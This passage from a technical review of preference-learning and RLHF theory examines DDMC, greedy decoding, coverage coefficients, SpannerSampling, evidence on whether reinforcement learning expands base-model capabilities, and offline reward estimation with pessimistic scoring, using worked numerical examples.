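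### What the experiments measured

Shin and colleagues tested DDMC on question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, and on conversations from HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. They embedded each prefix by averaging the last-layer hidden states of Llama-3-8B-Instruct over all its tokens. They grouped pairs of equal-length prefixes by how many final tokens they shared, and measured the average distance between the paired embeddings in each group. They used two distances, the difference in a linear score with all 4,096 weights equal to 1 and the Euclidean distance. Both tended to fall as the number of shared tokens rose. They found the same tendency on two more datasets and with three other distance measures.

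These distances don't measure utility, because the all-ones weights don't come from anyone's preferences. Two answers with similar scores may not be equally good. DDMC also has to hold for every pair, and the average distance can fall even if a few pairs, such as "37" and "47", move far apart. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that they verified the assumption only on average.

Averaging over tokens could also produce much of the trend on its own. If a new token had the same hidden state after two ten-token prefixes, adding it would multiply the distance between their averages by 10/11, whatever the texts meant. For one-token prefixes, it would halve the distance. Real hidden states depend on the earlier tokens, so these factors won't be exact, but a test of DDMC needs to separate this effect from any convergence in value.

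The researchers also simulated EOFUL with responses of 30 tokens, choosing among the 15 most likely tokens at each step. The utility combined a score based on the language model's probabilities with a linear score whose weights were all 0.5. Regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, and in late rounds EOFUL's responses closely resembled those of a greedy learner that knew the true weights. But the researchers measured regret against this same greedy learner, so the regret doesn't include any utility lost by choosing tokens greedily.

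The sample responses suggest that this loss can be large. In one late round, EOFUL scored 28.34 and the greedy benchmark scored 22.87; Shin and colleagues note that greedy decoding isn't always optimal. In another, the benchmark scored −2.99, while a learner with the signs of all the weights reversed produced partly garbled text that scored 56.36. The benchmark could not have fallen so far short if DDMC held for this utility and the single-level deviation were small.

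### Single tokens that decide the answer

Experiments on mathematical reasoning give more direct evidence about wrong tokens. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*, Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025) started with school math problems that a model had solved by always choosing the most likely token. They replaced each token in turn with the model's second or third choice, then let the model finish by again choosing the most likely token at each step. They called a token critical if both replacements led to a wrong answer.

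Often fewer than 12% of tokens were critical, which partly supports Shin and colleagues' view that most single deviations do little harm. But at 12%, a 200-token solution would contain 24 critical tokens. The definition also excludes tokens where only one of the replacements was fatal.

Ruan and colleagues then fine-tuned models on the critical tokens alone. Across 11 math benchmarks, this raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 48.3% to 59.2%, compared with 52.8% for training on all tokens. Training on the same number of high-entropy tokens, where the model was least certain, reached 55.4%. For Llama-3.1-8B, training on critical tokens was only half a percentage point better than training on all tokens.

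Other researchers have found similar tokens by different methods. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a search for "pivotal tokens", which sharply change a model's chance of success, and uses them to build DPO pairs that differ in one token. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) reports that the most common branching points on competition problems are digits, variables and operators. In *Finding the Cracks* (2026), replacing critical tokens improved accuracy much more than replacing random ones.

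An ordinary-looking token can determine whether a response is correct. In an example from *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026), Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote "There are 4 friends" followed by a comma, and then left the birthday host out of its count. When the researchers reduced the model's general bias towards frequent tokens, it wrote "invited" instead of the comma, included the host and got the right answer. This illustrates the point but isn't a controlled test, because the intervention also affected later tokens.

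### Looking several tokens ahead

Shin and colleagues also offer a weaker assumption, k-DDMC, which applies only after adding the same k tokens to both prefixes. A gap can widen as long as it has closed again by then. Under this assumption, the algorithms choose k tokens at a time by comparing every combination. The researchers outline how their proofs would extend to this case but leave the detailed analysis to the reader.

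With k = 2, the learner would compare all two-digit answers to 40+7 and find 47. But if the answer to another sum has ten digits, and a partial answer earns nothing, the learner has to look ten tokens ahead. With n candidates per position, there are n^k combinations. If n is 15, this is 3,375 for three tokens and about 580 billion for ten. EOFUL has to compute an embedding for each combination, and GreedyETC has to collect ratings for each.

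### Greedy decoding and the most probable response

Ordinary greedy decoding picks a language model's most likely token at every step. Shin and colleagues apply their result to this method by treating a text's probability as its utility, and suggest that the result helps explain why greedy decoding often works well. But probabilities easily violate DDMC. Suppose two prefixes each have a probability of 0.3, and some token has a probability of 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other. Adding that token gives probabilities of 0.27 and 0.03, so the gap grows from 0 to 0.24. The guarantee is also weak for long texts, because even the most probable 200-token response may have a probability below ε, which puts every other 200-token response within ε of it.

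Even without DDMC, greedy decoding finds any response with a probability above 1/2, because each of its tokens must also have a probability above 1/2 given the earlier ones. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) proves that this threshold can't be lowered in general. For instance, a model might start with C 60% of the time and then choose among ten equally likely endings. The other 40% of the time, it starts with A and always finishes the same way. Greedy decoding starts with C and returns a response with probability 0.06, although the response that starts with A has probability 0.40.

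*Nash Equilibrium Text* (2026) gives a real example. When GPT-2, a small model from 2019, was asked which famous city is the capital of Spain, its greedy answer was "The city of Barcelona is the capital of Spain." After "The city of", "Barcelona" was only 1.15 times as probable as "Madrid", but the model couldn't change the city after writing the rest of the sentence. Greedy decoding doesn't always fail like this. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on a puzzle about trains, each model's greedy answer was correct and more probable than the reference solution.

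The most probable response may not be the one we want. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the most probable response is the right target only if every other response counts as equally wrong. If a model gives three wordings of the right answer a probability of 0.2 each and one wrong answer 0.4, the most probable response is wrong, even though the model gives the right answer 60% of the time. Shin and colleagues themselves note that sampling often beats greedy decoding in open-ended writing.

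### A linear optimum without a linear token-level form

So far the learner has needed to know which prefixes are good. Other theoretical work instead makes an assumption about the best policy. If rewards are linear in an embedding of the whole response, the best KL-regularized policy is a linear softmax policy over responses. It would be convenient if its next-token probabilities had the same form:

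π(a | s) proportional to π_ref(a | s) · exp(θ_h · φ_h(s, a)/β)

Here, s is the prompt and prefix, a is the next token, and each position h has its own features φ_h and weights θ_h. This form describes a language model in which training changes only the last layer. Foster and colleagues prove that the response-level form doesn't imply the token-level form.

For example, suppose each response has two tokens, each 0 or 1, and the reference model gives all four responses a probability of 1/4. The reward is β log 3 for (1, 1) and 0 for the others, so the optimum gives (1, 1) three times the probability of any other response. The embedding has one feature, which is 1 for the complete response (1, 1) and 0 for everything else, including both possible first tokens. The reward is exactly linear in this feature, with θ = β log 3.

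| Response | Weight | Optimum | Best linear token-level policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1/6 | 1/8 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1/6 | 1/4 |

The optimum starts with 1 with probability 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. But both first tokens have the same feature, so for any θ, a linear token-level policy starts with 1 with probability 1/2, as the reference model does.

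The value of the prefix is missing. In the token-by-token formula from earlier, the exponent for a token is the change in V. V(s) is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's completions of s. After a first token of 1, this average is (3 + 1)/2 = 2, so V is β log 2. After a first token of 0, the average is 1, so V is 0. The optimum therefore gives 1 twice the weight of 0, which yields the probability of 2/3. The optimal policy has a token-level form, as it always does for a single response, but that form isn't linear in these features.

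In this example, the best linear token-level policy does only slightly worse than the optimum. With β = 1, its KL-regularized objective J is 0.35, compared with 0.41 at the optimum. The gap is larger if the weight on (1, 1) is 297 instead of 3. The optimum then produces (1, 1) 99% of the time, while a linear token-level policy still starts with 1 only half the time, and J is 4.32 at the optimum and 2.50 for the best linear token-level policy. Foster and colleagues prove that the optimum can give a single response a probability arbitrarily close to 1 even when every linear token-level policy gives that response at most 1/2.

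Adding a feature that distinguishes the two first tokens would fix the example. In general, the token-level form requires the differences in V between possible next tokens to be linear in the features at every position. At the last position V is just the reward, so a linear reward is enough. At earlier positions V depends on an average of exponentials over all possible endings, and this average usually isn't linear even when the reward is. Foster and colleagues therefore treat the token-level form as a separate assumption. This assumption allows faster algorithms that depend on how well the reference model covers good tokens instead of good complete responses.

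A more flexible network can represent nonlinear values, but it may not be able to compute them quickly. In the earlier factoring example, the best policy nearly always writes the correct factors if β is low enough. A network that quickly computed this policy's next-token probabilities could therefore factor large numbers by writing the digits one at a time. Knowing how good each possible first digit is requires solving the problem that the rest of the response is supposed to solve.

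### Estimating the value of a prefix

If a learner knew V for every prefix, it could sample from the best policy token by token without DDMC or linear features. Scores for complete responses don't provide these values directly. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) compares two training losses with the same optimum. One sums the token errors over a response and squares the total, which requires only the final reward and V at the start. The other squares each token's error before summing, which requires V at every prefix. If a two-token response has errors of +1 and −1, the first loss is 0 even though both tokens are wrong, and the second is 2.

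Developers could score prefixes with an ordinary reward model, but Rashid, Wu and colleagues warn in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* that reward models usually learn only from complete responses, which can lead to poor choices between partial ones. For example, a reward model might reasonably give "3" and "4" the same low score as answers to 40+7, since both are wrong, even though "4" is the first digit of the correct answer, 47.

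A better option is to train a network to predict the final reward from a prefix. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) does this and combines the predictions with the frozen reference model's scores for each token. It predicts the expected reward when the reference model finishes the response, which differs from V. In the two-token example with β = 1, the expected reward after a first token of 1 is half of log 3, or 0.55, whereas V is 0.69. The method would therefore choose 1 as the first token with probability 0.63 instead of the optimal 0.67. With a weight of 297, the probability would be 0.95 instead of 0.99. Both policies are much closer to the optimum than the even split from the linear features.

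We can also recover V from a trained policy. As in the token-level reading of DPO, the policy's log-ratios give the change in V at each token, so adding them up from the start gives V for every prefix. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) uses this relation to train models, and *VIMPO* (2026) uses a similar one for ordinary expected reward, so that PPO-style training needs no separate critic. During training, though, the policy isn't yet optimal, and its errors carry over to the values recovered from it.

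The most direct approach is to let a model finish each prefix many times and record the results. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) uses this method to find the tokens at which a model's chance of solving a problem suddenly drops. With 64 completions per prefix, a 200-token solution requires 12,800 completions averaging about 100 tokens each, or about 1.3 million tokens in total. This total grows with the square of the solution's length, because a longer solution has more prefixes and longer completions. The estimated success rates are also noisy. When the true rate is 50%, the difference between the estimates for two neighbouring prefixes has a standard error of about 0.09, so a real drop of 0.1 is hard to distinguish from chance.

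The noise is worse when good completions are rare. Suppose a prefix leads to a correct proof once in 1,000 attempts, a correct proof has a reward of 1 and β is 0.1. The true V is 0.31, because the formula gives a successful completion about 22,000 times the weight of a failed one. But a sample of 64 completions has a 94% chance of containing no correct proof, which makes the estimate 0. If the sample contains one, the estimate is 0.58. A learner that relies on these estimates will usually abandon the prefix, even though the best policy would favour it over a prefix that never leads to a proof.

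## How far the reference model covers good responses

In the last example, sampling failed because the reference model completed the proof only once in 1,000 attempts. If it had succeeded one time in five, 64 completions would have been more than enough. We could therefore make an assumption about the reference model instead of the set of responses. If the model already produces good responses reasonably often, a learner can find them by sampling, even if nothing links the value of one string to that of another.

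### The coverage coefficient

Foster and colleagues measure this with the coverage coefficient, the largest ratio between the best KL-regularized policy's probability for a response and the reference model's:

C = maximum over x and y of π_opt(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)

If C is 100, no response is more than 100 times as likely under the best policy as under the reference model. A learner that knew the rewards could then imitate the best policy by drawing responses from the reference model and keeping about one in 100, with better responses more likely to be kept.

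The KL penalty limits how large C can get. The ratio equals exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x). If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the numerator is at most exp(R_max/β). Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses, so it is at least 1. Therefore

C ≤ exp(R_max/β)

With R_max = 1 and β = 0.05, this is e^20, or about 485 million. Suppose one response to a prompt has reward 1 and all others have reward 0. The table shows what happens as the good response gets rarer.

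| Reference probability | Optimal probability | Ratio | Regret of the unchanged reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 0.999 | 100 | 0.76 |
| 1 in a million | 0.998 | 998,000 | 0.31 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.33 | 327 million | 0.02 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.0005 | 485 million | 0.00002 |

In the first two rows, the ratio roughly equals the number of samples needed to see the good response once. In the later rows it levels off, because the penalty for making such a rare response common would exceed its reward. The limit on C therefore doesn't mean that a learner can always find good responses. In the last row, even the best policy hardly ever gives the good response, so a learner that never finds it has almost no regret.

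### Paying for ratings and paying for samples

Foster and colleagues count ratings and computation separately. In their framework, the learner can't look through all responses and instead calls a sampling oracle, which takes a prompt and returns one response and its embedding. The weak oracle samples only from the reference model, while the strong oracle samples from any linear softmax policy that the learner specifies. They measure computation by the number of oracle calls. A learner can sample many responses and ask for ratings on only a few.

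Online DPO makes no such selection. In each round it fits a policy to all the comparisons so far, samples two responses from that policy and gets a label for which is better. Xie, Foster and colleagues prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) that this can fail with only two possible responses, if the reference model rarely gives the better one. Nearly every round then compares the worse response with itself. The DPO loss on such a pair is log 2 whatever the policy, so these comparisons don't change the policy. If the better response has a probability of one in a million, it first appears after about 500,000 rounds, each of which uses a comparison.

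Foster and colleagues summarize this result as requiring on the order of min(C, exp(R_max/β)) ratings. The bound they prove has a much smaller exponent. Under that bound, Online DPO can stay at least 1/8 short of the optimum for ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds, which is about 134,000 when β is 0.01 but only about 6 when β is 0.05.

XPO, which Xie and colleagues propose as a remedy, adds one term to the DPO loss:

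α · (sum of log π(y) over responses y drawn from the reference model)

Training minimizes the total loss, so this term lowers the probability of typical reference responses and moves probability to others. The constant α controls the strength of this effect. The term is a form of optimism, like the uncertainty bonus in LinUCB. A policy's log-ratio β log(π/π_ref) represents r − V(x), so giving typical responses a low probability implies that V(x) is high and better responses exist. If the comparisons contradict this, the DPO part of the loss corrects it.

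XPO's guarantee depends on "coverability", which measures how well the best possible sampling distribution could cover every policy in the class, rather than on how well the reference model covers good responses. With two responses, an even split covers every policy to within a factor of 2. For text, this factor can be as large as the number of responses. If each of M responses has a policy in the class that gives it a probability of at least 1/2, no distribution can cover all these policies to within a factor below M/2. XPO's efficiency therefore again depends on an assumption about structure, such as the linear rewards behind its d²/ε² bound.

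Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, find a similar division when a model grades its own responses. Fine-tuning the model on the best of its samples works if it has good coverage, while a method that explores as XPO does can work without good coverage.

### Why computation depends on coverage

Saving ratings doesn't remove the need to find good responses. To prove this, Foster and colleagues consider a single prompt with one hidden response that the learner must discover. The learner may use the strong oracle to sample from any linear softmax policy π_θ, with θ of length at most 1. But π_θ makes the hidden response likely only if θ points almost exactly in the right direction, and a space of many dimensions has too many directions to try. The alternative is to keep sampling from the reference model until the response turns up, which takes about C draws.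 Unless the learner has at least an eighth of all possible responses rated, the number of samples is at least of order

min( e^(β²d/2), e^(1/(2β)), C )

This establishes that no algorithm can avoid the effects of poor coverage in general, but the bound is modest at realistic sizes. With d = 4,096 and β = 0.05, the first term is 167. For that d, the bound peaks at about 3,000, when β is 1/16. It becomes prohibitive only when β is much smaller and d much larger.

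### SpannerSampling

Foster and colleagues' SpannerSampling algorithm needs only the weak oracle, and the number of ratings it uses does not depend on C.

1. For each prompt in a first batch, draw a pair of responses from the reference model and compute the difference between their embeddings.
2. Check whether the pairs already rated cover that direction, using the same measure of uncertainty as LinUCB. If they do, discard the pair and draw another, up to a fixed number of draws. If they don't, get ratings for both responses and move on to the next prompt.
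3. Fit θ to the observed differences in reward by least squares.
4. For a new prompt, draw one response from the reference model for comparison. Then draw candidates for a second response, accepting each with a probability proportional to exp(a/β), where a is its predicted advantage over the first. If step 2's test marks the direction as uncertain, set a to zero.
5. Get ratings for both responses, refit θ and repeat step 4.

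Step 2 can discard millions of pairs without using any ratings, and it keeps only a limited number because there are only d independent directions. The rule for uncertain directions in step 4 limits how many candidates the learner has to sample. Without it, a wrong estimate of θ could lead the learner to favour responses that the reference model almost never produces, and it might need far more than C candidates to accept one.

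With rewards between 0 and 1, the number of ratings is of order d²/(β · min(ε, β)), ignoring logarithms, and the number of samples is of order C/β² times the square of the number of ratings. For d = 4,096 and β = ε = 0.05, this is 6.7 billion ratings. With C = 1,000, the bound on samples is about 2 × 10^25. Foster and colleagues leave open whether these exponents can be reduced. Each response from the algorithm's final policy also still requires about C draws from the reference model, so the algorithm doesn't produce an ordinary trained model.

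This unusual way of exploring seems to be necessary. Foster and colleagues call an algorithm proper if it collects ratings only on responses drawn from policies in the class it is learning, here the linear softmax policies. Online DPO and XPO are both proper. The researchers prove that no proper algorithm can always use few ratings and also run in polynomial time, even if the running time may grow polynomially with exp(1/β). The proof assumes the randomized exponential time hypothesis, which holds that even randomized algorithms need exponential time for 3-SAT, the problem of assigning true or false to variables to satisfy a list of conditions.

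In the proof, each response stands for a condition on true-or-false variables, and θ stands for a choice of their values. Unless θ satisfies many of the conditions, π_θ nearly always gives the same uninformative response. A proper learner therefore has to find values that satisfy many of the conditions before it gets any useful ratings. This also answers the earlier question about XPO's non-convex loss, because under the hypothesis no algorithm can always minimize that loss efficiently for linear softmax policies.

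### Coverage one token at a time

We can also compute the largest ratio for a single next token, given any prefix. If the best policy doubles the probability of every token in a response, this token-level coefficient is 2. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so a response of H tokens becomes 2^H times as likely, or about 10^30 times when H = 100. The limit on C still applies, so this is possible only if β is below about 0.014 when R_max is 1. With β = 0.05, the best policy can double the probability of at most 28 tokens in the same response.

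Even a confident model may rarely produce a particular response. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* points out that if a model gives each token in its most likely response a probability of at most α, the whole response of H tokens has a probability of at most α^H. For α = 0.9 and H = 100, this bound is about one in 38,000.

Foster and colleagues' multi-turn version of SpannerSampling works backwards from the last token, fitting a softmax policy for each position and collecting prefixes that are informative about its weights. The number of samples it needs is polynomial in the smaller, token-level coefficient, so a coefficient of 2 no longer requires 2^H samples. The number of ratings is polynomial in d and H. An action can also be a longer unit, such as a lemma in a proof, because the bounds don't depend on the number of actions.

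The algorithm requires the best policy's next-token probabilities to have the linear softmax form, which, as we saw, doesn't follow from linear rewards. It relies heavily on this assumption to estimate the value of prefixes it has never tried. Foster and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept, and its bounds depend on much worse powers of the other quantities than SpannerSampling's do.

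Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, obtain a similar improvement through more detailed feedback. In their model, each prompt has a single correct response of N tokens. If the base model (the pretrained model where training starts) gives that response a probability of α, a variant of policy gradient can learn to produce it nearly always from on the order of 1/α ratings. When α is no better than chance, this number can be exponential in N. If a process reward model instead checks the response after every token, the number grows only linearly with N and, at worst, with the size of the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a response of 20 tokens, this reduces the number from about 10^94 to about a million.

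The number of ratings needed can be exponential here, while SpannerSampling needs only about d² ratings, because the two results assume different rewards. Foster and colleagues assume that reward is linear in the embedding of the whole response, so ratings of bad responses help to predict which response is good. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu give every wrong response a reward of 0, so the learner gains almost no information from another wrong answer.

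### How pretraining provides coverage

A single worst-case ratio can be misleading. Suppose a model answers 99% of prompts correctly half the time, and the other 1% correctly once in a million attempts. The coverage coefficient is about a million, although 16 attempts are almost always enough for 99% of the prompts. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, replace the maximum with a coverage profile. For a target policy π and a model π_0, it is

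Cov_N = probability that π(y | x)/π_0(y | x) ≥ N, for y drawn from π

In the example, Cov_16 is 1% if the target policy always answers correctly but otherwise keeps the model's wording. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Chen and colleagues prove that Cov_N determines how well this method works. With about N samples, it falls short of the target policy by an amount of the same order as Cov_N.

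They then ask why predicting the next token should give a model good coverage. Training lowers the KL divergence from the data to the model, and a low divergence implies good coverage, but this argument suggests that N must be about exp(KL/ε) for a shortfall of ε. The divergence for a whole response usually grows with its length, and if it is 6, a shortfall of 0.1 would take about 10^26 samples.

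A model can cover the data well even when the KL divergence is large. Suppose one kind of text never appears in 1,000 training examples, and the model learns to give it a probability of zero, which makes the KL divergence infinite. If that kind of text made up more than 0.3% of the data, there would be at most a 5% chance of it not appearing in any of the 1,000 examples, so the share of the data that the model fails to cover is probably tiny. Chen and colleagues extend this reasoning to language models and show that coverage can improve with more data at a rate that barely depends on response length. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, coverage sometimes got worse while the KL divergence kept falling, and coverage predicted success better than the KL divergence did when N was large.

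The theorem assumes that the model class can represent the data distribution and that good responses have reasonable probability in the data. It therefore explains how a model can inherit coverage of the kinds of solutions people write, but not why the model would cover a proof unlike anything in its training data.

### Losing coverage during training

Best-of-N always samples from the same model, but reinforcement learning samples from a policy that keeps changing, so good coverage at the start may not last. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the probability of the best response can collapse even while the average reward rises.

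A small example shows how this can begin. Suppose a policy chooses among three responses: the best has reward 1 and probability 1/6, a decent one has reward 0.9 and probability 2/3, and a useless one has reward 0 and probability 1/6. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, changes each response's score in proportion to its probability times its advantage over the average reward. The decent response has a smaller advantage than the best one but is four times as likely, so its score rises faster. After one exact gradient step with a learning rate of 1, the average reward rises from 0.77 to 0.79, but the probability of the best response falls from 16.7% to 16.5%.

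Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which this decline continues until the best response is exponentially rare. Training then needs exponentially many steps to recover, although the base model gave the best response at least one time in six. A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't prevent this, because the penalty has to be weak for the policy to get close to the highest reward, and a weak penalty takes effect only after the best response has become rare.

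They address this by resetting the reference model to the latest policy at regular intervals. A strong penalty can then keep the policy close to its starting point within each stage, while the policy can still move far from the base model over several stages. For linear softmax policies on frozen features, they prove that the number of samples and gradient steps needed by variants of PPO and GRPO with these resets depends on the base model's coverage. Resetting also changes the goal, because the final policy no longer has to stay close to the base model, where the reward model's scores were most reliable.

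### Does reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

These results suggest that training can increase the frequency of responses that the base model sometimes gives but is unlikely to find those it almost never gives. In GRPO, for example, if every response in a group is wrong, all the rewards equal the group's mean, so every advantage is zero. With a success rate of one in 1,000 and groups of eight, every response is wrong in 99.2% of groups.

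Researchers test the prediction by comparing a model's pass@k before and after reinforcement learning. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the debate over the results as unresolved.

Several results support the view that training mostly amplifies responses the original model can already produce. Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that trained models do much better on the first attempt, but that base models often catch up when given enough attempts, according to Qu's *Primitives and Paths* (2026). *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school math problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning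 Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained five models and found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points.

Other results suggest the opposite. Qu describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which a model first learned individual functions, such as f and g, without seeing them combined. Reinforcement learning then taught it to compute f(g(x)), and the skill transferred to new settings. Qu also cites 2026 work by Bansal and colleagues, who applied reinforcement learning directly to partly pretrained models and improved their success both on the first attempt and at large k. When supervised fine-tuning came first, reinforcement learning mainly concentrated probability on fewer responses.

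Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the source of the improvement by changing how a base model generates text. They used Qwen3-4B on 120 problems from AIME, a high-school mathematics competition. One method sharpened the model's distribution, making its likely responses likelier. Another replaced the base model's token with the trained model's first choice at the about 4% of positions where the two models' first choices differed.

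| Method | Solved in 1 attempt, % | Solved in 16 attempts, % |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Base model, sharpened at selected positions | 9.8 | 24.2 |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35.0 |
| Base model with the trained model's tokens where they differ | 18.4 | 43.3 |
| Trained model | 19.3 | 40.0 |

Sharpening doesn't reproduce the gain, so reinforcement learning does more than make the base model's likely responses more likely. This is still compatible with amplification, because the best KL-regularized policy multiplies the base model's probabilities by a function of the reward. It therefore favours correct responses, whereas sharpening favours likely ones, whether or not they are correct. With 256 attempts, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone, which suggests that training also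 reduces coverage somewhat.

Part of the disagreement is about measurement. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 23% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts. Lucky guesses may therefore partly explain why a base model catches up at large k. Qu makes this point in general terms and recommends checking the reasoning behind a sample of the correct answers.

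The rest may come from training on other prompts. Foster and colleagues' lower bound concerns a single prompt, where the learner must keep sampling until a good response appears. Real training uses many prompts and a shared network. Suppose a solution needs three steps, each of which the base model gets right 1% of the time, so it completes the solution once in a million attempts. If training on easier problems rewards each step separately and raises each step's success rate to 90%, the model will complete the solution 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning would then have turned a practically unreachable response into a common one, although at every stage it only amplified something the current model already did.

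Qu's experiments with three small models fit this account. Models that had mastered every individual step could still fail to improve if they never sampled a complete solution during training. A modest amount of supervised training on combined steps made reinforcement learning effective. Cai and colleagues likewise added solutions from a stronger teacher in each of three rounds, for about 20 problems near the limit of the model's ability. Average pass@256 rose to 9.8 points above that of the base models. This shows that a little coverage helps a lot, but not that reinforcement learning alone can supply it.

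Zhang and colleagues and Cai and colleagues trained models with at most 8 billion parameters, using only mathematics problems, so their results may be weak evidence about much longer training on varied tasks. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* itself reports that 2,000 further training steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%.

### Covering an answer without covering its wording

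The same AIME experiment shows that a model can cover correct answers far better than it covers particular strings. In a mixed response of average length, about 250 tokens came from the trained model. Each had a probability of at most 1/2 under the base model, because another token had a higher probability. The base model would therefore have produced all 250 with a probability below 10^−75. Yet the base model solved 30% of the problems within 16 attempts, using different wording and different solution methods.

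Huang and colleagues therefore measure coverage by the total probability of all the best responses to a prompt. Foster and colleagues' coefficient, C, behaves similarly when every correct response earns 1 and every other earns 0, because the best regularized policy raises the probability of all correct wordings by the same factor. But when β is low, C is sensitive to small preferences among correct wordings. Suppose a reference model answers correctly half the time, using 1,000 equally likely wordings. If all of them earn 1 and β is 0.05, C is 2. If raters score one wording 1 and the others 0.8, C rises to 104. Huang and colleagues' measure changes even more, falling from one half to one in 2,000, because only one wording now counts as best.

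Coverage is also hard to measure in practice. Computing the coefficient requires the best policy's probabilities, which nobody knows, and a maximum over all prompts and responses. Chen and colleagues note that their coverage profile can't generally be estimated either, because it depends on the unknown distribution behind the training data, though it can be when a model learns from a teacher whose probabilities are available. Sampling can reveal good coverage, since a few correct answers give a rough success rate, but it is much less informative when coverage is poor. After 256 failures, we can be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1.2%, but we can't tell whether it is one in 1,000, which more sampling could detect, or one in 10^30, which is too small to detect by sampling.

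## What preference-learning guarantees promise and what training does

Coverage also matters for estimating rewards, because people can only compare responses that some model has produced. Theorems about learning from preferences combine several of the assumptions discussed so far. We check each assumption against practice for two of these theorems, one for offline learning, where the learner has a fixed set of human comparisons, and one for online learning, where it collects new comparisons as it goes.

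### Estimating rewards from a fixed dataset

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study the offline case. They assume that the reward is θ · φ(x, y) for a known d-dimensional embedding φ, and that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. The learner picks the estimate θ_est that makes the n recorded choices most probable. This is ordinary reward-model training with everything except the last layer frozen.

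Let Δ_i be the difference between the two embeddings in comparison i. The theorem limits the typical error in predicted reward differences:

E = √( average over i of [(θ_est − θ) · Δ_i]² )

If the comparisons cover every direction of the embedding space, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

E ≤ C · S · √((d + log(1/δ))/n), where S = 2 + e^D + e^(−D)

Here D is the largest possible size of a reward, and C is a constant that Zhu and colleagues don't specify. The factor S comes from the shape of the logistic function. If two responses have equal rewards, raising one response's reward by 0.1 raises its win rate by 2.5 percentage points. If its reward is already 5 higher, the same increase adds only 0.06 points, so the learner needs far more comparisons to detect it.

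With d = 4,096 and a million comparisons, √(d/n) is 0.064. If D = 5 and C = 1, S is about 150 and the bound is 9.6. If true and estimated reward differences both lie between −5 and 5, no prediction can be off by more than 10, so a bound of 9.6 is almost uninformative. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take about 9 billion comparisons.

Even this may be too favourable. Latham and Moharrami restate the bound with 2D in place of D, because two rewards between −5 and 5 can differ by 10. S is then about 22,000 and the bound about 1,400. Zhu and colleagues also use 2D in a related theorem.

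The actual error is probably much smaller, because the proof treats every comparison as maximally lopsided. If every pair instead differed by 1.7, the value that would explain how often the InstructGPT labelers agreed, standard large-sample theory would give an error of about √(7.7 · d/n), or 0.18. The bound does correctly imply that four times as many comparisons halve the error.

Comparing such bounds can lead people to choose the less accurate method. The InstructGPT team split each ranking into pairs. Zhu and colleagues compare this with fitting a model of the whole ranking. Their error bound for the whole-ranking method has an extra factor of K² for K responses, or 81 for nine responses. But they show that this method is more accurate with enough data, and it was more accurate in their simulations. They suspect that the extra factor comes from a loose proof.

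### Why the highest estimated reward can mislead

As we saw with linear heads, a small average error doesn't guarantee a good policy. Suppose the data contain a million comparisons of A with B, in which A wins 70% of the time, and a single comparison of C with B. C is a bad response that beats B only 20% of the time, but it happens to win this comparison. The rewards that best fit the data give C the highest value allowed. A policy that picks the response with the highest estimated reward picks C, and more comparisons of A with B can't correct the mistake. The mistake hardly affects E, because C appears in only one comparison in a million.

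Zhu and colleagues prove that this kind of failure can persist however many comparisons the learner has. They construct a problem with four responses in which the plain policy's average shortfall never drops below 0.1. When they simulated this problem with 10 to 500 comparisons, the estimate of θ improved with more data but the plain policy didn't.

Their remedy is pessimism, which scores each response by the lowest reward consistent with the data. For a single prompt, the score is

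θ_est · (φ − v) − b · √((φ − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − v))

where Σ is the average of Δ_i Δ_iᵀ, b is the bound on E, and v is a reference embedding, such as that of a common response. LinUCB adds a similar uncertainty term to encourage exploration. An offline learner subtracts it because it can't collect more data to find out whether an uncertain response is good.

In the example, let v be the embedding of B. With D = 5, C = 1 and δ = 0.05, b and the penalty for A are both about 0.34, which lowers A's score from 0.85 to 0.51. The penalty for response C is 1,000 times larger, because its direction appears in only one comparison in a million. The learner therefore picks A.

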